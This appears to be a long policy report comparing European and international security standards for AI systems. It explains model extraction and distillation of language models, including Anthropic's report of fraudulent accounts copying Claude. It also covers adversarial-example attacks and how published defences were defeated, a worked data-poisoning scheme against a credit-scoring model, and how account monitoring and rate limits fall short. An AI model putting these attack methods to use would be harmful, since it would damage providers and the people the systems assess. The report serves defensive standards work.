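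Reuters reported that distillation could undercut US limits on selling advanced chips to China, because developers there can build on American models' abilities. Anthropic, which supports those limits, argues that distillation makes them more necessary, because distilling at large scale also requires advanced chips. Both claims could be true if distillation takes fewer chips than developing the same abilities independently but still takes many.

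### Four defences and their costs

**Rate limits** restrict how many queries a customer can send in a given time. They offer almost no protection to a simple model, because copying one can take fewer queries than ordinary use. A logistic regression with 100 inputs can be copied with 101 queries, while an employer with 500 applicants needs 500. Limits are more relevant to language models, but the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported average only about 670 per fraudulent account, which an honest software developer could easily exceed. A limit that counted related accounts together would work better, but Carlini and colleagues warn that the provider would have to pool records of its users' queries, putting their privacy at risk.

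**Coarser outputs** give the attacker less information per query. If the CV tool returned only "interview" or "reject", a competitor would have to search for the point where the answer changes. In a range of 10 years of experience, ten queries can locate that point to within about 0.01 years, but the competitor would have to repeat the search for every input. The table shows the average number of queries that Tramèr and colleagues needed with and without probabilities.

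| Type of model | With probabilities | With labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 | 827 |
| Logistic regression, several classes | 260 | 26,000 |
| Small neural network | 5,410 | 108,200 |

The copies made from labels alone were also slightly less accurate, though they still agreed with the originals on at least about 99% of test inputs. Rounding the probabilities was a weaker defence. Rounding to four or five decimal places made no difference to attacks on logistic regressions with several classes, and even with rounding to two places, the attacker did far better than with labels only.

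Coarser outputs are also less useful to honest customers. A recruiter who sees only "interview" can't tell an applicant who scored 61 from one who scored 95. Coarser outputs do little against distillation, because customers are buying the text itself. A provider can hide the model's step-by-step reasoning and show only the final answer, but Anthropic says Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning from its outputs. Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for honest users to check an answer.

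**Account monitoring** means looking for patterns across many queries. Anthropic describes the signs as large volumes of repetitive prompts that target a narrow capability. A single prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts do not. Monitoring is the only one of the four defences with a documented success against large-scale distillation, since Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. But MiniMax may already have collected much of what it wanted by the time it was detected.

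Monitoring also produces false alarms. Suppose a provider has a million honest accounts and 24,000 fraudulent ones, and its detector flags 90% of the fraudulent accounts and 1% of the honest ones. It would flag 21,600 fraudulent accounts and 10,000 honest ones, so almost a third of the flagged accounts would be honest.

Watermarks can help to prove that a model was copied, though they don't prevent copying. One method uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two halves before each token is generated, and makes the model slightly more likely to choose from one of them. In ordinary text, about 50% of tokens come from the favoured half. If 600 of 1,000 tokens do, that is 6.3 standard deviations above the number expected by chance. A model trained on watermarked text may show a weaker form of the same bias. If 51% of its tokens came from the favoured half, the original provider would need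 about 40,000 tokens of the copy's output to find a difference of 4 standard deviations.

A copier can weaken the signal by having another model rephrase the answers first. People also publish so much AI-written text on the web that honest developers may collect watermarked text without knowing it, so a faint signal doesn't prove that a company used fraudulent accounts. The CV tool returns only a score, so its provider would have to secretly alter the scores of some unusual CVs and check whether a competitor's tool gave the same altered scores. Some of those CVs could belong to real applicants, so this method is a poor choice for any system that makes decisions about people.

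### Why audits look like attacks

A bias auditor could learn exactly what to look into from the same three queries that let a competitor copy the simple CV tool. The weights they reveal would show the cause of a disparity more clearly than any set of selection rates. A weight of −0.52 on time away from work means that each year away multiplies an applicant's odds of being rated suitable by e^−0.52, or 0.59. Parents who took two years of leave would have about a third of the odds of otherwise identical applicants.

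Auditing a more complicated tool takes many more queries. An auditor might send 2,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in whether they contain a career gap. The provider would see 4,000 nearly identical queries about a narrow subject, which is the pattern that monitoring for distillation is designed to detect. A rate limit strict enough to prevent someone from copying a simple model would also prevent the audit.

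Coarser outputs are a more balanced measure because they hinder attackers more than auditors. Suppose the average scores of two groups differ by a fifth of a standard deviation, and an auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With full scores, the auditor needs about 390 CVs from each group. With only "interview" or "reject", the auditor needs about 620 if the tool selects half of the applicants and 1,280 if it selects one in ten. That is up to about three times as many queries, while the attackers in the 2016 experiments needed 20 to 100 times as many. But without scores, the auditor can no longer see whether a different cut-off would have been fairer.

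Controls on who may open an account can affect outside researchers most. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because copiers exploited these routes most often. An academic studying bias would naturally use them too. Carlini and colleagues chose their five models because OpenAI was willing to give permission in advance. Requiring the provider's permission is reasonable for an attack on trade secrets, but a provider with a biased product has an obvious reason to refuse an auditor.

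The same study suggests a way to reconcile secrecy with outside testing. The researchers got permission, had OpenAI confirm their results and then deleted all the data from the attack. A provider could give auditors a named account with full scores and a high query limit, on condition that they delete any copy they make. Auditors would also need the right to publish their findings, since several of New York's audit firms had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. But if the provider alone chose the auditors, it could choose the least demanding ones.

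### What the European standards ask for

ETSI's provision 5.2.2-2 requires developers who offer an API to outsiders to apply controls that mitigate attacks through it. One example it gives is limiting how fast customers can query the model, to make reverse engineering harder. The provision sets no number, so a developer could conform with a limit of 10,000 queries a day and still have a logistic regression model copied in the first minute. It also doesn't specify whether the limit should apply to each account or to groups of related accounts, which matters most for distillation. A better version would require developers to state how good a copy someone could make within the limit, from one account and from many.

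Provision 5.2.5-4 recommends, but does not require, that developers evaluate outputs to ensure that users can't reverse engineer "non-public aspects of the model or the training data". This is the right test for parameter recovery. A developer that had checked in 2023 what customers could learn by combining the bias setting with log-probabilities might have found the leak in the last layer before outside researchers did.

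The same wording is a poor fit for distillation. Every good answer shows what a model can do, so no developer can ensure that outputs reveal nothing, and it isn't clear whether a capability that any customer can use counts as "non-public". A strict reading would also hinder auditors. The weight that the CV tool puts on career gaps is a non-public aspect of the model, and a developer could cite the standard to justify hiding it. ETSI could avoid this by adding that controls on copying must still allow independent testing. It already recommends independent security testers, but the developer or operator picks them.

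The draft cybersecurity standard for the AI Act, prEN 18282, deals with copying in clause 10.4, on measures against confidentiality attacks, and clause 11.6, on testing. The free sample shows only the headings of these clauses, but it includes CEN-CENELEC's definition of a confidentiality attack, which covers extracting sensitive information about training data, model parameters or "proprietary system behaviour".

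Recovering parameters clearly fits this definition. Distillation may fall under "proprietary system behaviour", but the draft also defines confidentiality as not disclosing information to unauthorised people. Someone who opens an account under a false identity is unauthorised, but when a paying customer breaks a contract by using the answers to train a competing model, the provider has disclosed those answers willingly. The final text should specify whether such use counts as an attack, since providers would have to monitor ordinary customers to detect it.

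Clause 10.4 has the same five headings as the clauses on poisoning, and the 2024 attack shows how they could apply. A provider could prevent the leak by restricting the bias setting, detect an attempt from millions of unusual queries, and respond by suspending the account. Resolving it is harder, because the attacker still has the layer even after the provider changes the API. The provider also can't recall a distilled copy. It could try to limit the damage by releasing a better model, but MiniMax's quick switch suggests that whoever made the copy would start copying the new model.

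For clause 11.6, a provider could test the CV tool by trying to copy it as a competitor would. It would fix a number of queries, train a copy on the answers and measure how often the copy agrees with the original on new CVs. It would also need a baseline to interpret the result. If a model trained on public data already agrees with the tool on 85% of CVs, and the copy agrees on 88%, the tool's answers added little, even though 88% is high. A test for distillation would instead measure how much the answers improve another model, which would be far more expensive for a large language model.

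The draft covers high-risk systems, so it would apply to the CV tool but usually not to a general chatbot like Claude, although other providers can choose to follow it. Its stated aim is resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, and copying alters none of these. Copying mainly harms the provider, while the tool's bias harms the rejected applicant. There is good reason to put outside testing ahead of protection against copying when the two conflict, because the standard is meant to support a law on safety and fundamental rights. The German comment period on the draft closed on 15 July 2026, according to DIN, eight weeks before the US agencies published their advisory.

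## Testing image classifiers against deliberately altered inputs

Anyone who has copied a model can use the copy to look for inputs that the original will get wrong. Researchers have studied this kind of evasion most thoroughly in image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes such as "cat" or "lorry". An ordinary classifier that correctly labels almost 95% of a standard set of test pictures can mislabel all of them after changes that people would hardly notice. Many defences that seemed to solve this problem failed when somebody who knew how they worked attacked them.

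### How small changes add up

The simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a model has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker can move each input by at most 0.1. If the attacker raises every input with a positive weight and lowers the others, the score rises by

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1.

If the model accepts any score above zero, an input that scored −0.7 now scores 0.3 and passes, although no part of it has changed much. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave the general rule in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). If an input has n values, the weights have an average size of m, and each value can change by at most ε, the score can move by εmn. Images are easy targets because they contain so many values. Even an image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values.

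Random changes mostly cancel out. If the attacker chose the direction of each change at random, the score would typically move by only about 0.03. A classifier that works well on images from a noisy camera can therefore still be easy to fool with deliberate changes.

For any classifier f, the attacker's problem is to find the alteration δ that does the most damage within the limit:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

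where x is the picture, y is its correct class and L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the answer is. The size ‖δ‖ can mean the largest change to any single colour value, or the straight-line distance between the two pictures (the square root of the sum of the squared changes).

No formula solves this for a neural network. But an attacker who has the parameters can calculate the gradient, which shows how the loss responds to a tiny change in each input. The gradient-sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, moves every input by the full ε in whichever direction increases the loss:

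x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL).

On a linear model, this is exactly the attack described above. It raised the error rate of a simple model for telling handwritten 3s and 7s apart from 1.6% to 99%. Stronger attacks take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one.

The linear example explains why many small changes matter, but it isn't a full account of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they, too, behave in a largely linear way. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) provides evidence against this. In its experiments, networks did not respond linearly all the way from a picture to its altered version, as the argument implies they would, and they were less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. Results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, are also evidence against the argument.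 According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), the gradient-sign method caused an error rate of 63% to 69% whether ε was 2 or 32 steps on the 255-step colour scale. In a linear model, the larger limit would have done 16 times the damage to the score.

In a physical attack, someone who wants to fool a car's camera usually can't edit its pixels but can put stickers on a road sign. A sticker changes only a small area of the image, but it changes those pixels by more than any strict per-pixel limit allows, even if every driver can still read the sign. It also has to work from different distances and angles and in different light, so the attacker designs it to succeed on average over many simulated views. A classifier's results against faint noise are therefore weak evidence of how it handles stickers.

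### Nine defences and attackers who knew them

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted by ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, whose developers claimed they worked even against an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning they hid the information attacks use without making the model much harder to fool. The researchers' new attacks defeated six of these seven completely and the other partly.

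Some defences compressed the picture or reduced its number of colours before classifying it. Both steps involve rounding, which has no useful gradient because most small changes to the picture have no effect and the rest cause a sudden jump. The researchers ran the picture through the real defence but calculated the gradient as if the rounding had changed nothing. This was accurate enough because a compressed picture looks much like the original.

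Other defences added randomness, for example by resizing each picture by a random amount, which made a single gradient calculation unreliable. To attack these, the researchers averaged the gradient over many random versions. A third group of defences "cleaned" the picture with a generative model, which took so many steps of calculation that the gradient shrank to nothing or became enormous. The researchers replaced this long calculation with a simpler one that gave a usable gradient.

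The table compares some of the original results with those of the new attacks.

| Defence | Accuracy under attack, original paper | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros) | 50% | 0% |
| Compressing or rebuilding the picture | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (cleans the picture with a generative model) | 46% | 9% |

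The original teams had tested their defences, but not thoroughly enough. For example, the team that developed random resizing had considered an attack that covered more of the random choices, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible".

Thermometer encoding is the most worrying case because it made a model easier to fool while making its test results look better. When its developers combined it with adversarial training, which trains a model on altered pictures, they reported 80% accuracy under attack. The new attack reduced this to 30%, while adversarial training alone kept 47%.

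There was a warning sign in the original results. Altered pictures made with a different model reduced accuracy to 67%, but a direct attack with full knowledge reduced it only to 80%. An attacker who knows more should never do worse, so the direct attack must have been faulty. Athalye and colleagues list other signs of this kind:

- A one-step attack beats a many-step attack.
- Random search finds errors that a gradient attack missed.
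- Raising the limit on changes doesn't make the attack more successful.
- An attack with no limit at all still fails on some pictures.

A testing laboratory could check for all of these without inventing a new attack, so they would suit a standard well.

The researchers mainly recommend adaptive attacks, which the tester designs after the defence is final and with full knowledge of how it works. If the developer then changes the defence, the tester has to start again. The researchers also want claims that somebody could prove wrong, such as 90% accuracy when no colour value changes by more than 0.031 (on a scale from 0 to 1) and the attacker has full access.

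Measured accuracy also depends on how the tester combines the results of several attacks. Suppose two attacks each fool a classifier on 40% of pictures, with no overlap. A developer who reports the result of either attack alone can claim 60% accuracy, but an attacker who tries both on every picture reduces accuracy to 20%.

Even a good test can only show that the attacks the testers tried have failed. The measured accuracy is therefore an upper limit, which a better attack may lower.

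### What the leaderboard shows

One response to these failures was to standardise the attacks. AutoAttack is a set of four attacks that needs no tuning, so developers can't make their results look better by choosing weak settings. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses it to compare defended classifiers. The best results are below. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of tiny pictures in 10 and 100 classes. The limit is the largest change allowed to any colour value.

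| Test pictures | Limit | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

An undefended model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has an accuracy of 94.78% on unaltered images and 0% under attack. The adversarially trained model that held up in the 2018 study now scores 44.04% under attack. The best result has risen by almost 30 points since then, but the best defended model still gets about one in four attacked images wrong, in a test with only ten classes.

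A standard set of attacks such as AutoAttack doesn't replace adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. When researchers added a component called MeanSparse to the top CIFAR-10 model, its accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack adapted to MeanSparse lowered this to 73.10%, slightly below the original model's AutoAttack result. The accuracy of a second model with MeanSparse fell from 72.08% to 68.94%. RobustBench records the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model and invites outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack seems to overestimate a defence. The ImageNet figure in the table is an AutoAttack result for another MeanSparse model, so it may also be too high.

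The leaderboard also can't show how well the vision models of 2025 and 2026 resist attack, because its newest model dates from 2024, as Bunzel (2026) notes in *VanillaBench*. It omits some earlier results too. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports beating the ImageNet record of the time by 11.4 points after adversarial training on a very large collection of web images. That puts its model at about 71%, well above the best ImageNet model in Bunzel's data. Altered inputs can also mislead language models, and their developers have the same difficulty showing that a defence will hold.

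### Adversarial training and what it costs

Almost all of the leading models use adversarial training. The developer chooses the parameters θ that minimise the average loss on the worst alteration of each picture:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

The developer alters a batch of pictures to fool the current model, trains the model on the altered pictures with their correct labels, and repeats this with the next batch. Each batch needs new attacks because the model keeps changing. If each attack takes ten steps, training needs roughly 11 times as much computation as usual. The top CIFAR-10 model was also trained on 300 million synthetic images, compared with 50,000 images in the original training set.

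To make a classifier more resistant to attack, the alterations in its training pictures have to be deliberate. In an early experiment on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9% by training on deliberately altered pictures. Adding random noise of the same size to the training pictures instead left the error rate between 86% and 90%.

The linear example helps explain why training against an attacker can reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures. The attacker can lower a correct answer's score by ε times the total size of the weights, which is 0.1 × 10 = 1. Training against this attacker is like subtracting 1 from every correct answer's lead over the cut-off. The model can reduce this penalty by ignoring faint clues that the attacker could easily reverse, but those clues helped it classify ordinary pictures.

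Bunzel compared 186 defended models with ordinary ones. Among models with the same network design, the defended ones were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate, depending on the pictures and the limit. The comparison is rough because the figures for ordinary models come from other publications, which used different training methods.

How much accuracy a defended model appears to lose on unaltered pictures depends heavily on the baseline. The top defended CIFAR-10 model is only 1.1 points less accurate than the leaderboard's undefended model, but it makes more than 12 times as many mistakes as the best undefended model, which reaches 99.50% accuracy.

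Whether this is worth it depends on how often attacks happen. If a share a of all pictures are attacks, and the ordinary model fails on all of them, the defended model is more accurate overall when

93.68 × (1 − a) + 73.71 × a > 99.50 × (1 − a),

which is when a is above about 7%. Against the leaderboard's weaker undefended model, 1.5% is enough. This treats all mistakes as equally costly, and one successful attack on a security gate may matter more than a hundred ordinary errors. A provider should at least have to state which ordinary model it used for comparison and how common it expects attacks to be.

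The loss of accuracy may also differ between classes or groups of people, but RobustBench and Bunzel report only overall accuracy. Suppose the correct answer's score exceeds the cut-off by an average of 2 points for group A and 1 point for group B, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and an attack reduces every margin by half a point.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 97.7% | 84.1% | 13.6 points |
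| Accuracy under attack | 93.3% | 69.1% | 24.2 points |

The same attack does over three times as much damage to group B because more of its members were already close to the cut-off. Adversarial training could reduce this difference, but it could also make accuracy on unaltered images less equal between the groups. If the model recognises group A mainly from strong clues and group B mainly from faint ones, training it to ignore the faint clues will mostly reduce accuracy for group B.

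A provider could therefore make a system more resistant to attack, as Article 15 of the AI Act requires, while pushing it outside the tolerance in its bias profile. Two teams working from separate standards might each report success. To prevent this, a standard could require the provider to repeat its tests for each group after adding a defence, using both ordinary and deliberately altered inputs.

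### Certified robustness

Certified defences guarantee mathematically that no alteration below a certain size can change the answer, including alterations nobody has thought of yet. In randomised smoothing, a widely used method, the system makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

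Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common class, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that the answer can't change if the attacker moves the picture by a straight-line distance of less than

R = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. Moving the picture by a distance d can lower the first term by at most d/σ and raise the second by at most d/σ. The runner-up can't overtake until the two meet, which happens at distance R. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01,

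R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16.

The system can only estimate pA by classifying noisy copies. If 100 copies all get the same class, pA is at least 0.933 with 99.9% confidence, which certifies a radius of 0.75. If 1,000 copies all get the same class, the radius is 1.23. The guarantee is therefore statistical, and it can require a thousand classifications for a single picture. A larger σ can extend the radius, but it also hides more of the picture and makes the classifier less accurate.

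A radius of 1.16 is small. Spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, it allows each colour value to change by less than one of its 255 steps. A 20 by 20 pixel sticker that turned white into black would move the picture by a distance of about 35, or 30 times the certified radius. The certificate also doesn't cover a rotated or blurred picture unless the change falls within the radius.

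A certificate does not show that the classifier's answer is right. If the classifier mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, the certificate guarantees that it will make the same mistake on pictures within the certified radius. A poisoned model can also receive certificates, because the trigger for its backdoor may change a picture by more than that radius.

Other methods give certificates without random noise, by calculating the range of scores that altered pictures could produce. RobustBench lists one such model with a proven accuracy under attack of 32.24%. The AutoAttack test reduces the model's accuracy to 32.64%, so the true figure must lie between the two. Much less is known about the top model's accuracy under attack, for which 73.71% is only an upper limit. But the certified model's accuracy on unaltered pictures is just 44.73%, which few buyers would accept.

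### What the standards would require

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers how to assess the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 is an overview, part 2 covers formal methods, and part 3, still a draft, covers statistical methods. According to StandICT.eu, an EU-funded project that supports work on standards, part 3 focuses on how to select, apply and manage statistical methods. All three parts address how to test a network, but none sets the result it must achieve.

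A formal method proves that a property holds for every input in a given range. The proof is easy in the linear example. If an input scores 1.3 above the cut-off and no permitted alteration can lower its score by more than 1, no attack within the limit can succeed. For a large network, the calculated range of scores is often too wide to prove anything.

Statistical methods use a sample of inputs to estimate how often a system fails. They suit accidental errors, but can badly mislead a tester who samples random alterations to learn about attacks. If the tester tried 10,000 random alterations on the linear model, the largest rise in the score would typically be about 0.12, while an attacker could raise it by 1. A standard on statistical methods should therefore specify whether the results are evidence about accidental errors or about attacks.

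ETSI's provision 5.1.2-2 is much more ambitious. Developers and system operators "shall" design and build their systems to "withstand" adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failures. Read literally, this would rule out every image classifier in the tables above, since even the best fails on a quarter of attacked pictures. ETSI can hardly have meant that, because provision 5.1.3-4 accepts that risk remains after developers and operators have applied controls.

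If "withstand" allows some attacks to succeed, the provision doesn't specify how many, by which attacker or with how large an alteration. All seven teams whose defences failed in 2018 could have cited test results to claim that their systems withstood attack. ETSI refers assessors to a separate document, TS 104 216, for how to evaluate a system against the standard. Its technical report on security testing, TR 104 066, includes gradient-based attacks that require full knowledge of the model. Those teams would have found it much harder to meet a requirement to use adaptive attacks of this kind and to publish the limit on alteration size and the resulting accuracy.

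The draft cybersecurity standard for the AI Act, prEN 18282, comes closer to this. Clause 10.3 covers measures against "adversarial attacks or model evasion", and clause 11.5 covers adversarial testing, with a heading on "attacker knowledge assumptions". CEN-CENELEC therefore evidently expects providers to address how much an attacker knows, which is where the 2018 defences went wrong. The final text should require providers to assume that the attacker fully knows the defence, unless they can justify assuming less. Secrecy is a weak justification, because altered pictures made with one model often fool another, and an attacker may be able to copy the provider's model.

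The draft's definition of an adversarial example requires a "small perturbation" but does not say how small or how to measure it. Model evasion is broader and covers any attack that makes a system behave incorrectly on particular inputs. Tests based on the draft's definition could therefore miss some evasion attacks, such as putting a sticker on a road sign, which may not count as a small perturbation.

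Clause 10.3 names both terms, so a provider would have to consider measures against stickers. But the headings of clause 11.5 mention only adversarial attacks, which a note in the draft describes as relying on adversarial examples, so a provider could argue that it has to test only against faint noise. CEN-CENELEC could prevent this by requiring tests against model evasion and asking providers to list the alterations that a real attacker could make. For the CV tool, that list would include hidden text, which tests based on a limit on pixel changes would miss.

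## Three security standards for AI systems compared

ETSI's EN 304 223 and prEN 18282 both deal with data poisoning, model extraction and evasion. In October 2026 ISO and IEC published a third general document on these attacks, ISO/IEC 27090. A company that sells AI systems in Europe could follow all three, but only prEN 18282, which is still a draft, is meant to give the company a presumption of conformity with Article 15(5) of the AI Act. No EU law relies on the requirements in EN 304 223, and ISO/IEC 27090 gives advice rather than requirements.

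### Where they come from and what force they have

EN 304 223 grew out of the *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that the UK's science and technology ministry, DSIT, submitted to ETSI as the basis for a global standard. When ETSI published the standard's first version that April, Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* (2025) found it hard to distinguish from the code, with the same 13 principles and five life-cycle phases. ETSI replied that the British bodies' work had been "foundational". In the European standard, ETSI still explains one definition by what "the voluntary Code" expects of companies.

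ETSI adopted the European standard on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. This duty does not apply to companies. Estonia's catalogue entry for ETSI's standard lists no EU directive or regulation that the standard supports.

The European Commission did request prEN 18282. During the comment period, CEN-CENELEC's catalogue listed 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date, but it is unclear whether the committee will meet it. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to speed up late AI standards by skipping the final vote if the comment stage has a positive outcome. The committee then addresses comments in the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this route, its narrow definition of an adversarial example could remain in the first edition even if the whole committee wants to change it.

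prEN 18282 may not take this route, since the quality management standard, EN 18286, did go to a final vote, which closed on 11 June 2026 according to CEN-CENELEC. If prEN 18282 moves at the same pace, the Commission would cite it in the spring of 2027, more than six months before the rules for hiring and credit systems start to apply.

The third document, ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (2026), came out on 14 October. Its stated aim is to "provide information" to organisations of any size that develop or use AI. According to *ISO/IEC 27090*, a guide by the consultancy ISO27001security, the document covers at least a dozen attacks, with about a page on how each one works, what it can lead to, and how to detect and mitigate it. An annex matches the attacks to stages of a system's life and to the assets they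 threaten. CEN-CENELEC adapted its own definition of data poisoning from an earlier draft of this document, so a provider could use the international standard to learn about an attack and the European one to show how it responded.

| | EN 304 223 | prEN 18282 | ISO/IEC 27090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Adopted December 2025 | Draft, open for comment May to July 2026 | Published October 2026 |
| Purpose | Minimum security for AI models and systems | Compliance with Article 15(5) of the AI Act | Information about attacks |
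| Written for | Developers, system operators, data custodians | Providers of high-risk systems | Any organisation that develops or uses AI |
| Structure | 13 principles in five life-cycle phases | Eight clauses, from a general framework to documentation | Attack by attack |
| Presumption of conformity | No | Only once the Official Journal cites it | No |
| Access | Free | Free sample, full draft on sale | On sale |

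### The 72 provisions of EN 304 223

ETSI divides its 13 principles into 72 numbered provisions. Of these, 49 contain a "shall" and the other 23 only recommend.

| Phase | Principles | Provisions | Provisions with a "shall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1–4 | 26 | 18 |
| Development | 5–9 | 31 | 22 |
| Deployment | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Maintenance | 11–12 | 8 | 3 |
| End of life | 13 | 2 | 2 |

The standard is strictest about planning and paperwork. All six provisions on the supply chain are binding, but only two of the six on testing and one of the four on monitoring a system in use are. Model extraction and evasion mostly happen after release, when the requirements are weakest.

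Each principle except the one on deployment names the organisations it mainly applies to. For a credit-scoring model, the software company that trains it is the developer, the bank that uses it is the system operator, and the credit bureau that controls the repayment records is a data custodian. A bank that builds its own model is both developer and operator. Developers must tell operators about threats they can't resolve, and operators must pass that information on to end-users.

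A refused loan applicant has no clear place in this scheme. The applicant isn't an end-user, because they don't use the system. ETSI also has a category called "affected entities", but defines it as individuals and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems or decisions based on them. Read literally, that excludes the applicant. The wording is probably a drafting mistake, but it matters because ETSI recommends that companies help affected entities during and after a security incident.

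### A credit-scoring system under the European draft

Suppose a company sells a credit score to 40 banks. Its model, trained on 500,000 past loans, predicts the probability that an applicant will default, and the banks refuse anyone whose probability is above 8%. Every month the banks upload new repayment records and the company retrains the model. The free sample of prEN 18282 contains only the headings of these clauses, so the company's answers are invented.

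Under clause 6 (**circumstances**), the company describes what the system is for, how banks use it and which assets need protection. CEN-CENELEC uses "environment" for long-term factors, such as the connections to 40 banks, and "circumstances" for short-term ones, such as a weekend when one bank changes its software and switches off its identity checks. The only annex with binding content covers AI-specific assets.

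Clause 7 covers **vulnerabilities**. The company retrains its model on repayment records that nobody checks, and it returns scores precise enough to help someone copy the model. Applicants can also make their bank statements look better before they apply.

**Threats** (clause 8). A fraud ring takes out 300 loans of €500 and repays them all on time, paying €40 in interest on each, €12,000 in total. Every borrower also makes a monthly payment to the same obscure online shop. After the next retraining, the model treats customers of this shop as reliable. The ring then takes out 100 loans of €20,000 through accounts with the same payments and disappears with €2 million. The ring has not broken into any computer, and a check for false data would find nothing because every repayment record is true.

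Clause 9 of the draft defines a cybersecurity risk as a combination of the size of a loss and its probability. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply.

| Threat | Chance in a year | Loss if it happens | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fraud ring poisons the data | 2% | €2,000,000 | €40,000 |
| Applicants disguise their spending | 100% | €400,000 | €400,000 |
| A competitor copies the model | 10% | €500,000 | €50,000 |

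These figures suggest dealing with disguised spending first. The company can count that kind of fraud because it sees it every year, but the 2% chance of poisoning is a guess. If the real chance were 20%, the two expected losses would be equal.

A note to the definition also describes the harm as being "to an organization". Suppose a poisoner makes the model refuse 200 reliable applicants. If banks earn €300 on each loan, they lose €60,000, which doesn't include the harm to the applicants. CEN-CENELEC does mention harm to safety, health and fundamental rights in the introduction, so a careful provider would record the harm to applicants separately.

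The draft doesn't set up its own risk management system. Clause 9.3 links the security risks that a provider accepts to the provider's wider controls. A companion draft, CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), covers those controls.

**Measures** (clause 10). Against the fraud ring, the company could fill in the five headings like this:

| Heading | Possible measure |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Ignore payments to any shop that fewer than 2,000 borrowers use |
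| Detect | Score each month's applicants with the old and new models, and investigate groups whose scores differ sharply |
| Respond | Go back to last month's model and hold any loans not yet paid out |
| Resolve | Remove the 300 records and retrain |
| Control | Advise banks to lend new customers no more than €2,000 |

The first measure raises the ring's cost from €12,000 to about €80,000, because the ring now needs 2,000 loans. The last measure cuts what the ring can take with 100 loans from €2 million to €200,000, even if every other measure fails. It also affects every honest new customer.

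Under clause 11 (tests and acceptance criteria), the company adds 300 invented loans to a copy of its data and retrains the model. It has decided beforehand that the predicted default rate of the shop's customers may fall by no more than half a percentage point. The rate falls from 9% to 3%, well below the banks' cut-off, so the model fails. With the rule on rare shops in place, the rate falls only to 8.8% and the model passes.

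CEN-CENELEC promises "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. According to the contents list, the clause on acceptance criteria fits on page 39 along with a clause on red-team testing (hiring people to attack the system) and the start of the clause on documentation. That is too little space to set numerical limits for many kinds of system, so the provider will probably have to set its own limits, as under the draft standard on bias.

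Another heading, "Life cycle triggers", suggests that certain events require a provider to test again. If every retraining counts as one, this company would have to run its tests 12 times a year and would need to automate them.

**Documentation** (clause 12). The provider documents the circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats and risks, then the measures and their tests, and finally the instructions for use. Since clauses 7 and 8 also have headings on linking vulnerabilities, threats and measures, an inspector should be able to trace the unchecked repayment records to the fraud ring, then to the rule on rare shops, and then to the test result. The inspector would notice a threat with no measure, but would need a list from elsewhere, such as ISO/IEC 27090, to find threats the company never thought of. The instructions matter most to the banks, which need to be told why they should limit loans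 to new customers.

### How much a company can leave undone

Both European texts let a company stop short of full protection, but on different grounds. A provider that relies on the draft's exception for unattainable techniques must at least justify its choice in writing. Under ETSI's looser provision 5.1.3-1.3, operators "shall" apply controls to the risks they have identified, but may take into account "the cost of implementation in line with their corporate risk tolerance".

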